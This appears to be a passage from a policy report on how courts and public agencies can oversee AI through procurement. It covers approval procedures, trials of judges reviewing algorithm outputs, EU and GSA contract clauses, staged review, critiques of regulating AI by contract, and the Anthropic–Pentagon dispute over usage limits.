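Green proposes a form of institutional oversight in which an agency must justify an algorithm in a written report, and the public or an elected body must approve that report. The agency first checks for red lines, which are uses that no gain in accuracy or supervision could make acceptable. Green's examples include facial recognition and predictive policing, and several American jurisdictions have banned or suspended police use of such tools. If the plan crosses no red line, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

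A decision needs discretion when officials must weigh conflicting goals in cases that are hard to classify in advance. An algorithm is trustworthy if rigorous tests show that it is accurate and fair at this particular task, and if its code, training data and development are open to inspection. Higher stakes call for stronger evidence. Green combines the two answers like this:

| | Low need for discretion | High need for discretion |
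|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, mainly or alone. The algorithm helps only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit. | People decide alone. |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mainly or alone. | People decide, mainly or alone. The algorithm helps only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit. |

Under this scheme, Wisconsin would have kept COMPAS out of sentencing because choosing a sentence takes a lot of discretion, the formula was secret, and nobody had validated the tool in the state. A bail score with an open formula and good local test results would be easier to justify, but the court would still need evidence that judges decide better with it. The Dane County trial found no significant improvement, so a court with the same tool and similar judges should decline it.

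People can disagree about where a decision belongs in the table. If bail only requires predicting who will miss a hearing, it needs little discretion, and a good score could decide most cases. If the judge must also weigh that risk against the defendant's job, children and right to liberty, the same score should play a small part at most. Officials who already want the software have a reason to prefer the first description, so defence lawyers should have a chance to dispute it before anyone looks at products. Green would ideally involve the public even earlier, when an agency is deciding which uses of algorithms are worth exploring. An agency that rejects an algorithm can still pursue other reforms.

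Green draws on two existing procedures for the approval stage. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments need the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology. They must publish a report on the technology's proposed uses, impacts and governance, and the council discusses the report at a public meeting before it votes. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the procedure already used for regulations, in which agencies publish proposals and the public comments on them.

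The second procedure is weaker because an agency that has answered its critics can usually go ahead even if most of the comments were hostile, whereas a city council can refuse. But a legislature that approved every court's software would gain some influence over how judges work. A council of judges could avoid that problem by publishing its own report, replying to comments in writing and voting in public, though this is less democratic than what Green has in mind.

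### The specification and the vendors

Consultation does little if officials have already decided what to do. In *Provisioning Digital Tools and Systems for Government Use*, Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024) criticise the American habit of decreeing a "solution" before talking to people. They recommend a design phase that involves several groups of stakeholders, with enough flexibility to revise the specification as the work goes on. A defence lawyer might point out, for example, that many "missed hearings" in the court's records are cases where the notice went to an old address, so a score trained on those records would partly predict who moves house.

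The US government's main guidance on buying AI is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), from the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management policy for federal agencies. According to JD Supra, it advises agencies to describe "outcome-based needs" and avoid "overly limiting requirements". A court that followed this advice might ask bidders to halve the number of missed hearings without detaining more people. A company that sends text reminders could then compete with one that sells a risk score.

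But if the specification states only an outcome, the vendor will decide how to treat gender or whether to count arrests as crimes, as happened in Wisconsin. The court should make those policy choices itself, though it can leave the method to the bidders.

To compare bids, the court needs the same information from each vendor. OMB's second memorandum on the subject, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, covers large language models. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies should ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, user resources, a way for users to give feedback, and a summary of the model, system or data. They may also ask about training, evaluations and changes by third parties, but should avoid forcing vendors to reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

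These documents come from the seller. Writing in Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises OMB's memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves. A court that relies on such evaluations may be comparing little more than how confident the vendors are. It should use the documents to choose which products to test for itself.

Even a correct accuracy figure can lead a court to choose the wrong product. Suppose vendor A's system errs in 4% of cases but shows only a score, so judges correct 20% of its errors and wrongly change 3% of its correct outputs. Vendor B's system errs in 6% of cases but shows the facts behind each score, so judges correct 70% of its errors and wrongly change 2% of its correct outputs. After review, about 61 errors per 1,000 cases remain with A and 37 with B. Green cites research in which the most accurate algorithm did not always lead to the best decisions. The court therefore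 has to test each product together with the judges who will use it.

### A trial with the future reviewers

Green proposes two rounds of experiments before adoption. Laypeople would use the algorithm first, perhaps through an online work platform, because such tests are quick and can expose a bad design. Practitioners would then use it in a laboratory. The agency should adopt the algorithm only if the results suggest that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions.

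For the bail score, an evaluator independent of the court and the vendor could prepare 200 test cases from closed files. The evaluator would plant errors in some of the outputs, such as a score that counts someone else's conviction, and each error would be clear from the records. The council should set a pass mark before the test starts so that it can't choose one to fit the result.

Suppose the evaluator plants errors in 40 of the outputs and leaves the other 160 correct. The judges fix 24 of the 40 errors and wrongly change eight of the 160 correct outputs. In the terms used earlier, d is 60% and f is 5%.

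Inside the trial, review looks like a success, because errors fall from 40 to 24 (16 missed and eight added). But errors were common only because the evaluator planted so many. If the system errs in 8% of real cases, the error formula gives a much less impressive result:

Error after review = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 7.8%

At five minutes a case, judges would spend about 83 hours reviewing 1,000 cases to reduce the number of errors from 80 to 78.

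The trial is also too small to settle the question. With 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from roughly 45% to 74%. The interval for f, calculated the same way, is about 2.6% to 9.6%. The next table changes one figure at a time and shows what would happen with a system that errs in 8% of cases.

| Assumption | Errors after review |
|---|---|
| d = 60%, f = 5%, as measured | 7.8% |
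| d at the low end (45%) | 9.0% |
| d at the high end (74%) | 6.7% |
| f at the low end (2.6%) | 5.6% |
| f at the high end (9.6%) | 12.0% |

The interval for f is narrower but affects the result more, because f applies to the 92% of outputs that are right. The true uncertainty is greater if a few judges made most of the mistakes.

These results mean the council should not sign a contract yet, but it need not reject the product. The evaluator can go through the eight spoiled outputs and 16 missed errors with the judges to look for a pattern. If the judges overlooked dates in small print, the vendor can redesign the screen. If they kept overriding low scores for one kind of defendant, the court can show them how those defendants behaved. The court could also limit review to the kinds of cases where the system often fails.

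A second trial should then include far more correct outputs. If it has 600 and the judges spoil 12 of them (2%), the interval for f would be about 1.1% to 3.5%. With a d of 60%, review reduces errors as long as f is below 5.2%. Even with a d of 45%, the limit would be 3.9%, still above the interval, so the council could be fairly confident that review helps. Adding 100 planted errors would make 700 cases, or about six hours of work for each of ten judges. If f stays near 5%, the council should try another product or buy none.

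Some judges should also decide the same cases without seeing the system's output, because review can improve on the system and still leave defendants worse off than if judges worked alone. Frequent planted errors can also make judges more alert, so the measured d may be too high.

In 2022 Green found no policy that required testing people and algorithms together before adoption. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) require the vendor to test the system, but not how people use it. A court that wants to test how its reviewers work with the system will have to write that into the tender, along with a plan for what to measure afterwards. Green suggests tracking overrides to check for racial disparities, and monitoring whether staff begin to feel less responsible for their decisions.

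### Terms that make later review possible

The European Commission's model clauses are a ready-made schedule that a public body can attach to its contract with a vendor. The closest American counterpart is a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government. GSA issued the clause ahead of formal rulemaking, effective 19 October 2026 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

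| Term | What people can do with it later | EU model clauses | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Find out what the judge saw | The vendor keeps the logs it controls until the contract ends, then hands them over | A summary of the steps and sources the system recorded |
| Test access | Run chosen cases through the system | The vendor tests before delivery, in the buyer's own setting on request | The government may run its own automated tests on the system its staff use |
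| Disclosure of limits | Learn which outputs to doubt | Accuracy for particular groups, and known conditions that may affect it | Guidance and documentation where compliance depends on how the agency sets up the system |
| Notice of changes | Retest before errors spread | New documents after each substantial modification | Notice within seven days of identifying a harmful change |
| Audit | Check the vendor's claims | Once a year and after any substantial modification | Evidence of compliance, and notice of material violations within 72 hours |
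| Suspension | Stop using a faulty system | A stop function for the people who oversee the system | The government may suspend use at any time |
| Exit | Leave without losing records or control of data | Handover of logs and of the buyer's data | Deletion of government data and custom-trained models, with written proof |

The EU clauses require the vendor to keep the logs it controls for the whole contract, which would solve the problem of the defendant who appeals after eight months. Real-time access is optional, and a court that wants to monitor its system should choose it.

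Another optional clause requires the vendor to give the buyer any information needed to explain how the system produced a particular output, including the source code, and to let the buyer share that information with the person affected. If Wisconsin's corrections department had bought COMPAS on these terms, Northpointe could not have kept the formula from Eric Loomis as a trade secret. But because the clause is optional, a vendor can try to negotiate it out of the contract.

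The EU clauses also leave gaps. They are a working document, not an official position of the Commission, and a buyer has to fit them into a larger agreement that covers matters such as price and termination. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update "really minor" and finds the accompanying commentary of little help here. A court therefore still needs a procurement lawyer, who should add an explicit right to suspend the contract.

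The GSA clause gives the government a stronger right to suspend a model. The June 2026 draft let it do so only until the vendor had dealt with the problem, but the final version has no such limit. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including terms a user accepts by clicking a button. Without such a rule, a judge who clicks "I agree" might appear to accept conditions that the court's lawyers had refused.

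Leaving a contract can still be expensive. If the government ends a contract because the vendor broke it, the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the vendor would pay at most $500,000, so if removing the system cost $1 million, the agency would have to pay at least half.

Seven days' notice also protects less than it seems to, because the week begins only when the vendor identifies the change. In that week, a state with 20,000 bail decisions a year makes about 380. A court could ask for notice before any planned change, as GSA's June draft did. The draft set a minimum of 30 days, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

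A right to test is of little use unless both sides know what counts as failure. The GSA clause lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. A court should instead name a measure and a limit, such as the largest acceptable share of wrong recommendations on its own reference cases.

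The clause applies to products built on language models, so an ordinary statistical bail score would fall outside it. It does cover AI features in document and productivity software, which matters to courts because an update can add a drafting assistant to a judge's word processor without a new purchase. State courts can copy the terms but may lack GSA's bargaining power. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that any buyer use each right during the pilot to see what is missing, for instance by running a test on the live system and retrieving a log.

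### Acceptance and updates

Under the EU model clauses, "delivery" occurs when the vendor tells the buyer that the system meets the agreed conditions and is ready for use. The court should therefore add its own acceptance step and withhold payment until the product passes. Technical staff can rerun the trial cases on the installed system and compare the outputs with those the judges saw. If the product has changed since the trial, the earlier results may no longer apply.

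Later updates raise the same difficulty. According to Zava, the GSA clause requires a vendor that replaces a model to make reasonable efforts to offer the new one alongside the old. The buyer should get at least 30 days to evaluate a major version and 15 for a minor one. Reasonable efforts don't guarantee this, and the vendor may not control the timing. If another company owns the underlying model, the vendor need only pass on that company's notice within five business days and do its best to arrange early access.

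In Zava's example, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 models 61 days later, on 30 November. OpenAI planned to close its own evaluation tools the same day, so a buyer that relied on them would have had to rebuild its tests at short notice. A court with its own reference cases and ten judges on call could repeat the 700-case trial within 30 days, but a court that first had to assemble the cases and judges probably could not.

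The vendor chooses the version numbers, so the court needs its own definition of a major update. It might measure what share of recommendations change when the new version runs on the reference cases. If fewer than 2% change and the new answers are no worse, technical staff could approve the update and tell the council. Above that level, the court would repeat the reviewer trial and the council would vote again. The old version should stay in use until the vote, provided it is still safe and available.

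Public bodies can improve an old contract when it comes up for renewal. OMB tells agencies to add its requirements for language models to existing contracts before using an option to extend them, if not sooner. Hickok considers OMB's scrutiny of existing contracts weak. A court can be stricter by refusing to extend any contract that lacks logs or test access.

### What current rules require before a system goes into use

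Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, revised in 2025, covers administrative decisions by federal departments but not criminal courts. Before launching a system, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. Experts must review systems above the lowest level, and a person must make the final decision at the top two levels. Departments that license a vendor's software must also keep the right to test it for purposes such as audits and court proceedings. How well the human decision protects people still depends on how well that person reviews the output, but the public can read the assessment before the system affects anyone.

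Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, among others, to assess how most high-risk systems will affect fundamental rights before first using them. A court would describe how and how often it plans to use the system, who the system might harm, how people will oversee it, and what the court will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The court must then notify the national authority of the results. Like the Act's other duties for systems that assist judges, this one starts on 2 December 2027.

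The assessment has two weaknesses as a check on buying. A court must complete it before using the system, not before buying it, so the court could sign a five-year contract and assess the consequences afterwards. The court must also notify the authority but doesn't need its approval. The Act's preamble suggests consulting affected groups and independent experts but does not require it. A court can do better by completing the assessment before it signs. The EU model clauses include an optional duty for the vendor to cooperate, but to get the vendor's help that early, the court would need to make it a condition of bidding.

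M-25-22 applies at an earlier stage, to federal solicitations issued after 1 October 2025, according to Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* lists requirements from the first identification of risks to the end of the contract, including performance monitoring and protection against dependence on one vendor. The memorandum also calls for different parts of an agency to work together on a purchase. This involves more officials, but people outside government need a separate way to take part in the decision.

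OMB memorandum M-26-04 adds a modest role for users. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to set up a way for staff to report language model outputs that violate the government's "Unbiased AI Principles". A court could go further and let judges and defence lawyers report any output that looks wrong. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it, so agencies that want to keep such reporting should build it into their own contracts and rules.

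UNESCO's 2025 *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* are the only one of these instruments written specifically for courts. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* explains that they address both judicial organisations and individual judges, and cover a system from procurement and design to continuing evaluation. Their principles include auditability and a clear division of responsibility. UNESCO offers them as a reference for national and local rules, so they are not binding until a country or court adopts them. Judges seem to want binding rules, since a strong majority of respondents to a UNESCO survey called for mandatory ones.

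### Loosening review in stages

A buyer can also decide in advance how much review a system needs and when that review can be reduced. For example, a state might let an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of skin treatments.

The state's plan requires a physician to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample. The most careful review comes at the start, when people know least about how the system behaves with real patients, and everyone has a fixed schedule to hold the vendor to.

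A clean record at each stage is only limited reassurance. If physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 500 patients without an error, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians would notice every error. A court that copies the plan should make each step depend on the results as well as the number of cases, and include some planted errors to check that its reviewers are still looking for errors.

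A reviewer who checks only a sample of outputs can take time to find a problem. If a system produces 200 outputs a week and 2% are wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 has about a one-in-three chance of seeing an error each week, and about a four-in-five chance over four weeks. This delay may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, since a doctor can usually change the prescription without lasting harm, but it would be unacceptable for bail, where a wrongly detained person would stay in jail until a reviewer happened to pick their file.

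Staged review suits court work in which mistakes are easy to reverse, such as sorting filings or transcribing routine hearings. The rules should also specify when review becomes stricter again. For example, reviewers might go back to checking every output after two serious errors in a month. A system should return to the first stage after a major update, because its record comes from the old version.

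## Why control at procurement can also fail

A court can control AI at procurement only if it knows about the purchase, has people who can judge the product, and has a vendor that will accept its terms. City governments in the United States often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven cities, conducted between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in IT or innovation departments. The researchers began with people they knew in four cities, who introduced them to contacts in others. Ten of the 19 worked in cities with more than 500,000 residents, so the study may understate the difficulties of small towns. The researchers interviewed no vendors, so the accounts of uncooperative companies come only from their customers.

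### How tools get past the purchasing office

The interviews revealed several routes that avoid a formal purchase with competing bids and a negotiated contract.

| Route | How the city gets the tool | What the city may skip |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost purchase | An employee pays with a city card | Competing bids, negotiation and sometimes any central review |
| Free service | An employee opens an account | The same checks, and the vendor's standard terms apply |
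| Donation | A company, foundation or university provides it | Competing bids |
| "Piggyback" contract | The city adopts another government's contract | Negotiating its own terms for AI |
| Update to existing software | The vendor adds an AI feature | A new decision to buy |

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI tools outside the formal procurement process. Their interviews show that such acquisitions are common, but the researchers didn't count purchases, so they can't establish that cities acquire most tools this way.

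Price is a poor guide to the harm an AI tool can do, although a procurement director explained that price limits are meant to direct attention to the riskiest purchases. Suppose a court lets staff spend up to $10,000 a year without review, and 40 clerks subscribe to a summarising tool at $20 a month each, for a total of $9,600 a year. If each clerk summarises 500 case files a year, the tool affects 20,000 cases without anyone having approved it.

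Cities can close much of this gap by reviewing AI tools regardless of cost. Three of the seven had set up a separate AI review, and one of them ran it through the online system that staff already used for purchases. An employee there was fairly confident that the review would catch any AI system, but someone could still open a free account in a web browser without going through it.

### What reviewers could not judge or demand

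The cities' usual software checks covered things like security and ease of use, but typically not whether a system's predictions were valid. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor. A privacy manager's department asked vendors for R-squared, a measure of how closely predictions fit the data, but didn't know what value would be good enough.

Buyers also lack time to question vendors' claims. Sanchez-Graells's *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* quotes the UN working group's 2025 finding that procurement staff have little opportunity to do so.

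Cities have tried to share expertise through the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments that publishes standard vendor questions and contract terms. Several of the cities had adopted parts of these. The questions help an inexperienced buyer, but each city still has to decide what error rate it will accept, and vendors sometimes refused to answer, claiming the information was their intellectual property. Employees also described vendors that would not give accuracy figures by demographic group. One contract limited a city to five support calls.

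A reviewer's authority inside the city affected whether a purchase went ahead. In one city, policy required an AI review before any purchase, and an IT director rejected a product because its vendor called basic performance information "proprietary". Elsewhere, reviewers had no power to refuse, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. This is good evidence that a veto can stop a purchase, but the study didn't measure whether residents suffered less harm in cities where reviewers had a veto.

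### Sanchez-Graells's case against regulation by contract

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, argues that procurement is the wrong place to regulate AI, even if public buyers have better staff. His argument is mainly about the United Kingdom, which relied on those buyers to turn broad principles such as fairness into contract terms.

Sanchez-Graells's *Some further thoughts on setting procurement up to fail* reproduces evidence given to the British Parliament in 2022, which set out three conditions for regulating by contract. The obligations must be clear, someone must be able to enforce them, and public bodies must have staff who can write and monitor them. Under official guidelines, buyers were supposed to try to address bias in their data before approaching vendors, which requires expertise many of them lack. The civil service had close to 4,000 vacancies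 for data and technology jobs at the time.

The government responded to its skills shortage with a purchasing scheme, worth up to £200 million over 42 months, that let public bodies buy AI and outside help with it. Sanchez-Graells objects that consultants take their knowledge with them when they leave, and that some firms both advise on AI and sell it. He also reports that in 2025 the National Audit Office, which examines government spending, found that government still had too few people with digital commercial skills.

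Vague terms are also hard to enforce. If a court's contract requires software to work 99% of the time, the court can measure the failures and reduce its payments. If the contract requires the software to be "explainable", the two sides can argue for months about whether an explanation is good enough. A financial penalty doesn't make the explanation better, and replacing the vendor may be expensive. Even the EU's model clauses leave the buyer to fill in the annex on accuracy.

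Sanchez-Graells points out in *Regulating public and private interactions in public sector digitalisation through procurement* that the purchasing office works for the department that wants the system but is also supposed to restrain that department. If a justice minister orders a bail-scoring system by spring, a purchasing team inside the ministry can hardly refuse. A separate office has more independence, but the ministry may be free to buy without it. After the contract is signed, the ministry and vendor may both prefer a quick test to a thorough one, and the purchasing office can't force them to run the thorough one.

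*Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (Sanchez-Graells, 2024) calls the British approach a "regulatory hallucination" because, like a chatbot's plausible but wrong answer, it suggests that public buyers can procure AI "confidently and responsibly". In a review of the article for Jotwell, Orla Lynskey describes how power can pass to the vendor. When a contract demands fairness but official guidance doesn't define it, the vendor can choose an industry standard or follow its own preferences. The risk score discussed earlier could not satisfy every measure of fairness for two groups at once, so under such a contract the vendor would decide which measure counted.

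These objections apply most strongly to open-ended promises. They apply less to a right to logs or a maximum error rate on a court's own reference cases, because both sides can check whether the vendor has complied. A ministry would also find it harder to pressure a judicial council with a veto than its own purchasing team, but someone would still have to enforce the contract after the council voted.

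### An authority that could refuse

Sanchez-Graells wants Parliament to set mandatory requirements and create an independent "AI in the Public Sector Authority" to enforce them. The requirements would cover matters such as data management and impact assessments, so buyers would not each have to write their own. Until public bodies had enough expertise, the authority would have to approve every project to develop, buy or use AI. It could later exempt well-understood uses and organisations that had proved their competence. Sanchez-Graells explains elsewhere that the authority's remit would include systems that public bodies build themselves, which procurement rules do not cover.

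This proposal takes the final decision away from people who want the product. The authority would still act before a system affected anyone, so the proposal does not support going back to output review as the main safeguard.

An authority would need many of the same scarce experts. If public bodies proposed 2,000 projects a year and each took ten working days to examine, the authority would need about 100 examiners working 200 days a year. With 20 examiners, it would have to cut each examination to two days or let a queue build up. Exemptions would reduce the work, but someone would have to know which uses are safe enough to exempt.

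Outside certifiers could help buyers assess AI systems, but the Open Contracting Partnership (2024), an organisation that works on public purchasing, warns that methods for auditing AI are unsettled. Buyers who can't tell a good system from a bad one may have the same trouble with auditors.

Sanchez-Graells proposes a design for the authority but gives no results from an existing one. The Dutch inspectorate's discovery of the OXREC faults shows that an outside body can find what users missed, but it came years too late to show that advance approval works. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, has included automated public decisions in its latest programme. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, interprets this as part of a move from "wait and see" towards a legal framework.

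### Systems that change after the purchase

A vendor can add AI to software that a city bought years earlier. Six of the employees interviewed by Johnson and colleagues described trouble switching off AI features in software their city depended on. One city stopped paying for the video-call service Zoom because it was uncomfortable with Zoom's AI notetaker. A court could also drop a video service, but would find it much harder to give up the software that holds all its case files.

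Requiring agencies to renew their approval of AI systems is a partial remedy. A draft US federal policy of 2023 would have required agencies to test AI that affected people's rights or safety under realistic conditions at least once a year, and again after significant changes. By August 2024, agencies would have had to stop using systems that did not comply, unless they obtained an extension or granted themselves a waiver. Sanchez-Graells welcomed the deadline but noted that the draft didn't explain when the government's budget office could challenge a waiver. The Trump administration has since revoked the final policy, so it provides little evidence about whether repeated approval works.

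Yearly tests also leave long gaps. Suppose an update to a bail score causes 1% of defendants to be wrongly detained in a state with 20,000 decisions a year. If the update could arrive at any time, a yearly test would find the fault after six months on average, after about 100 people had been wrongly detained. Testing every three months would reduce that to about 25. Testing each update before it goes live could prevent the harm, but only if the vendor gives notice and lets the court delay the update.

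### Models whose uses nobody listed

Some court software does a single task. Brazil's Supreme Court uses VICTOR to identify appeals that meet a particular legal requirement, and India's uses SUVAS to translate documents. UNESCO's draft guidelines for courts (2024) describe both systems. They also describe judges in Argentina who have used language models to summarise their decisions in plain language. A court can test VICTOR on old appeals, but it can't test a general-purpose model on every task a judge might think of later.

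A good result on one task may mean little for another. A judge can easily check a model's summary of a decision the judge wrote, but not its summary of evidence the judge hasn't read. A court could therefore approve each use separately and require a new test before staff add another. It could partly enforce this with a tool that accepts only finished judgments, but not with an open chat window, which accepts anything. None of the studies described here tested whether staff keep to a list of approved uses.

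### Who can set limits on use

The US defence department and Anthropic fell out in 2026 over who should decide what a general-purpose model may do. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, which it argued violated fundamental rights, or fully autonomous weapons, for which it argued AI was not yet reliable enough. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that they were negotiating a $200 million contract and that the department rejected any limits set by a private contractor.

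The department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Instead, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). In August, the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. According to MeriTalk, the judge accepted that the department was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

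In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the department's concern that restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) lists it as ongoing in November.

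In this dispute the vendor wanted limits and the buyer resisted them, the reverse of what the city employees described. The dispute supports Sanchez-Graells's view that a contract is a weak restraint on a public body that doesn't want one. Even if the courts finally rule for Anthropic, the department can choose a vendor that accepts its terms. Only legislation could impose the same limits whichever company won the contract.

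The buyer in this case also has unusual power. A county court can't threaten to cut a vendor off from all federal business, and a large vendor may lose little if the court buys elsewhere. Small courts could gain bargaining power by buying jointly. If 40 of them split the cost of the $200,000 examination from the earlier example, each would pay $5,000, and the vendor would risk losing 40 customers by refusing to provide test results.

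Open Future's *Public Procurement as a Strategic Lever for Digital Sovereignty* (2026) makes a similar case for the EU, where public bodies are among the largest buyers of digital technology. It argues that they could use their spending to shape the market, but concedes that their purchases have so far tended to lock them into closed products. Their spending could have this effect, but that is not yet evidence that large buyers get safer AI. Sanchez-Graells doubts that central buying would fully restore the balance of power and expects it to create its own management problems.

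Joint buying can also spread a bad choice. Cities that adopt another government's contract often can't renegotiate it, so they get the protections the first buyer negotiated but lack any right to logs or tests that it failed to secure. Forty courts buying together should therefore put their best lawyers and technical staff on the first contract, and each court should run a small test on its own cases before joining.

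### Tools that nobody bought

In the UNESCO survey, 44% of respondents had used AI for work, but only 9% reported guidelines or training. The respondents included judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court staff, so the survey doesn't show that 44% of judges used AI. The figures were collected between September 2023 and April 2024, which also makes them old for a fast-changing technology.

A more recent poll of public servants, cited by the Open Contracting Partnership (2025), found that over 60% had experimented with AI and 35% had received some guidance. The two surveys covered different groups, so the higher figures don't prove that guidance has improved. But in both, many more people had used AI than had received guidance on it.

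The faulty AI-assisted court orders mentioned earlier came from the offices of two American federal judges, who explained the errors in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against office policy. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order. Both offices issued their orders before completing the usual checks.

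Stricter purchasing rules would probably not have prevented either mistake, because people can open these tools in a browser without the court buying anything. A ban also didn't prevent the mistake in Neals's office. A court could offer staff an approved tool to give them less reason to use their own, but none of the studies described here measured whether this works.

Checking the output is a strong safeguard against invented precedents. A clerk can look up every cited case and compare every quotation with the original before the judge signs, whether a chatbot or a colleague wrote the draft. These checks won't reveal a relevant precedent that the draft left out, so someone also has to research the legal question without relying on the draft.
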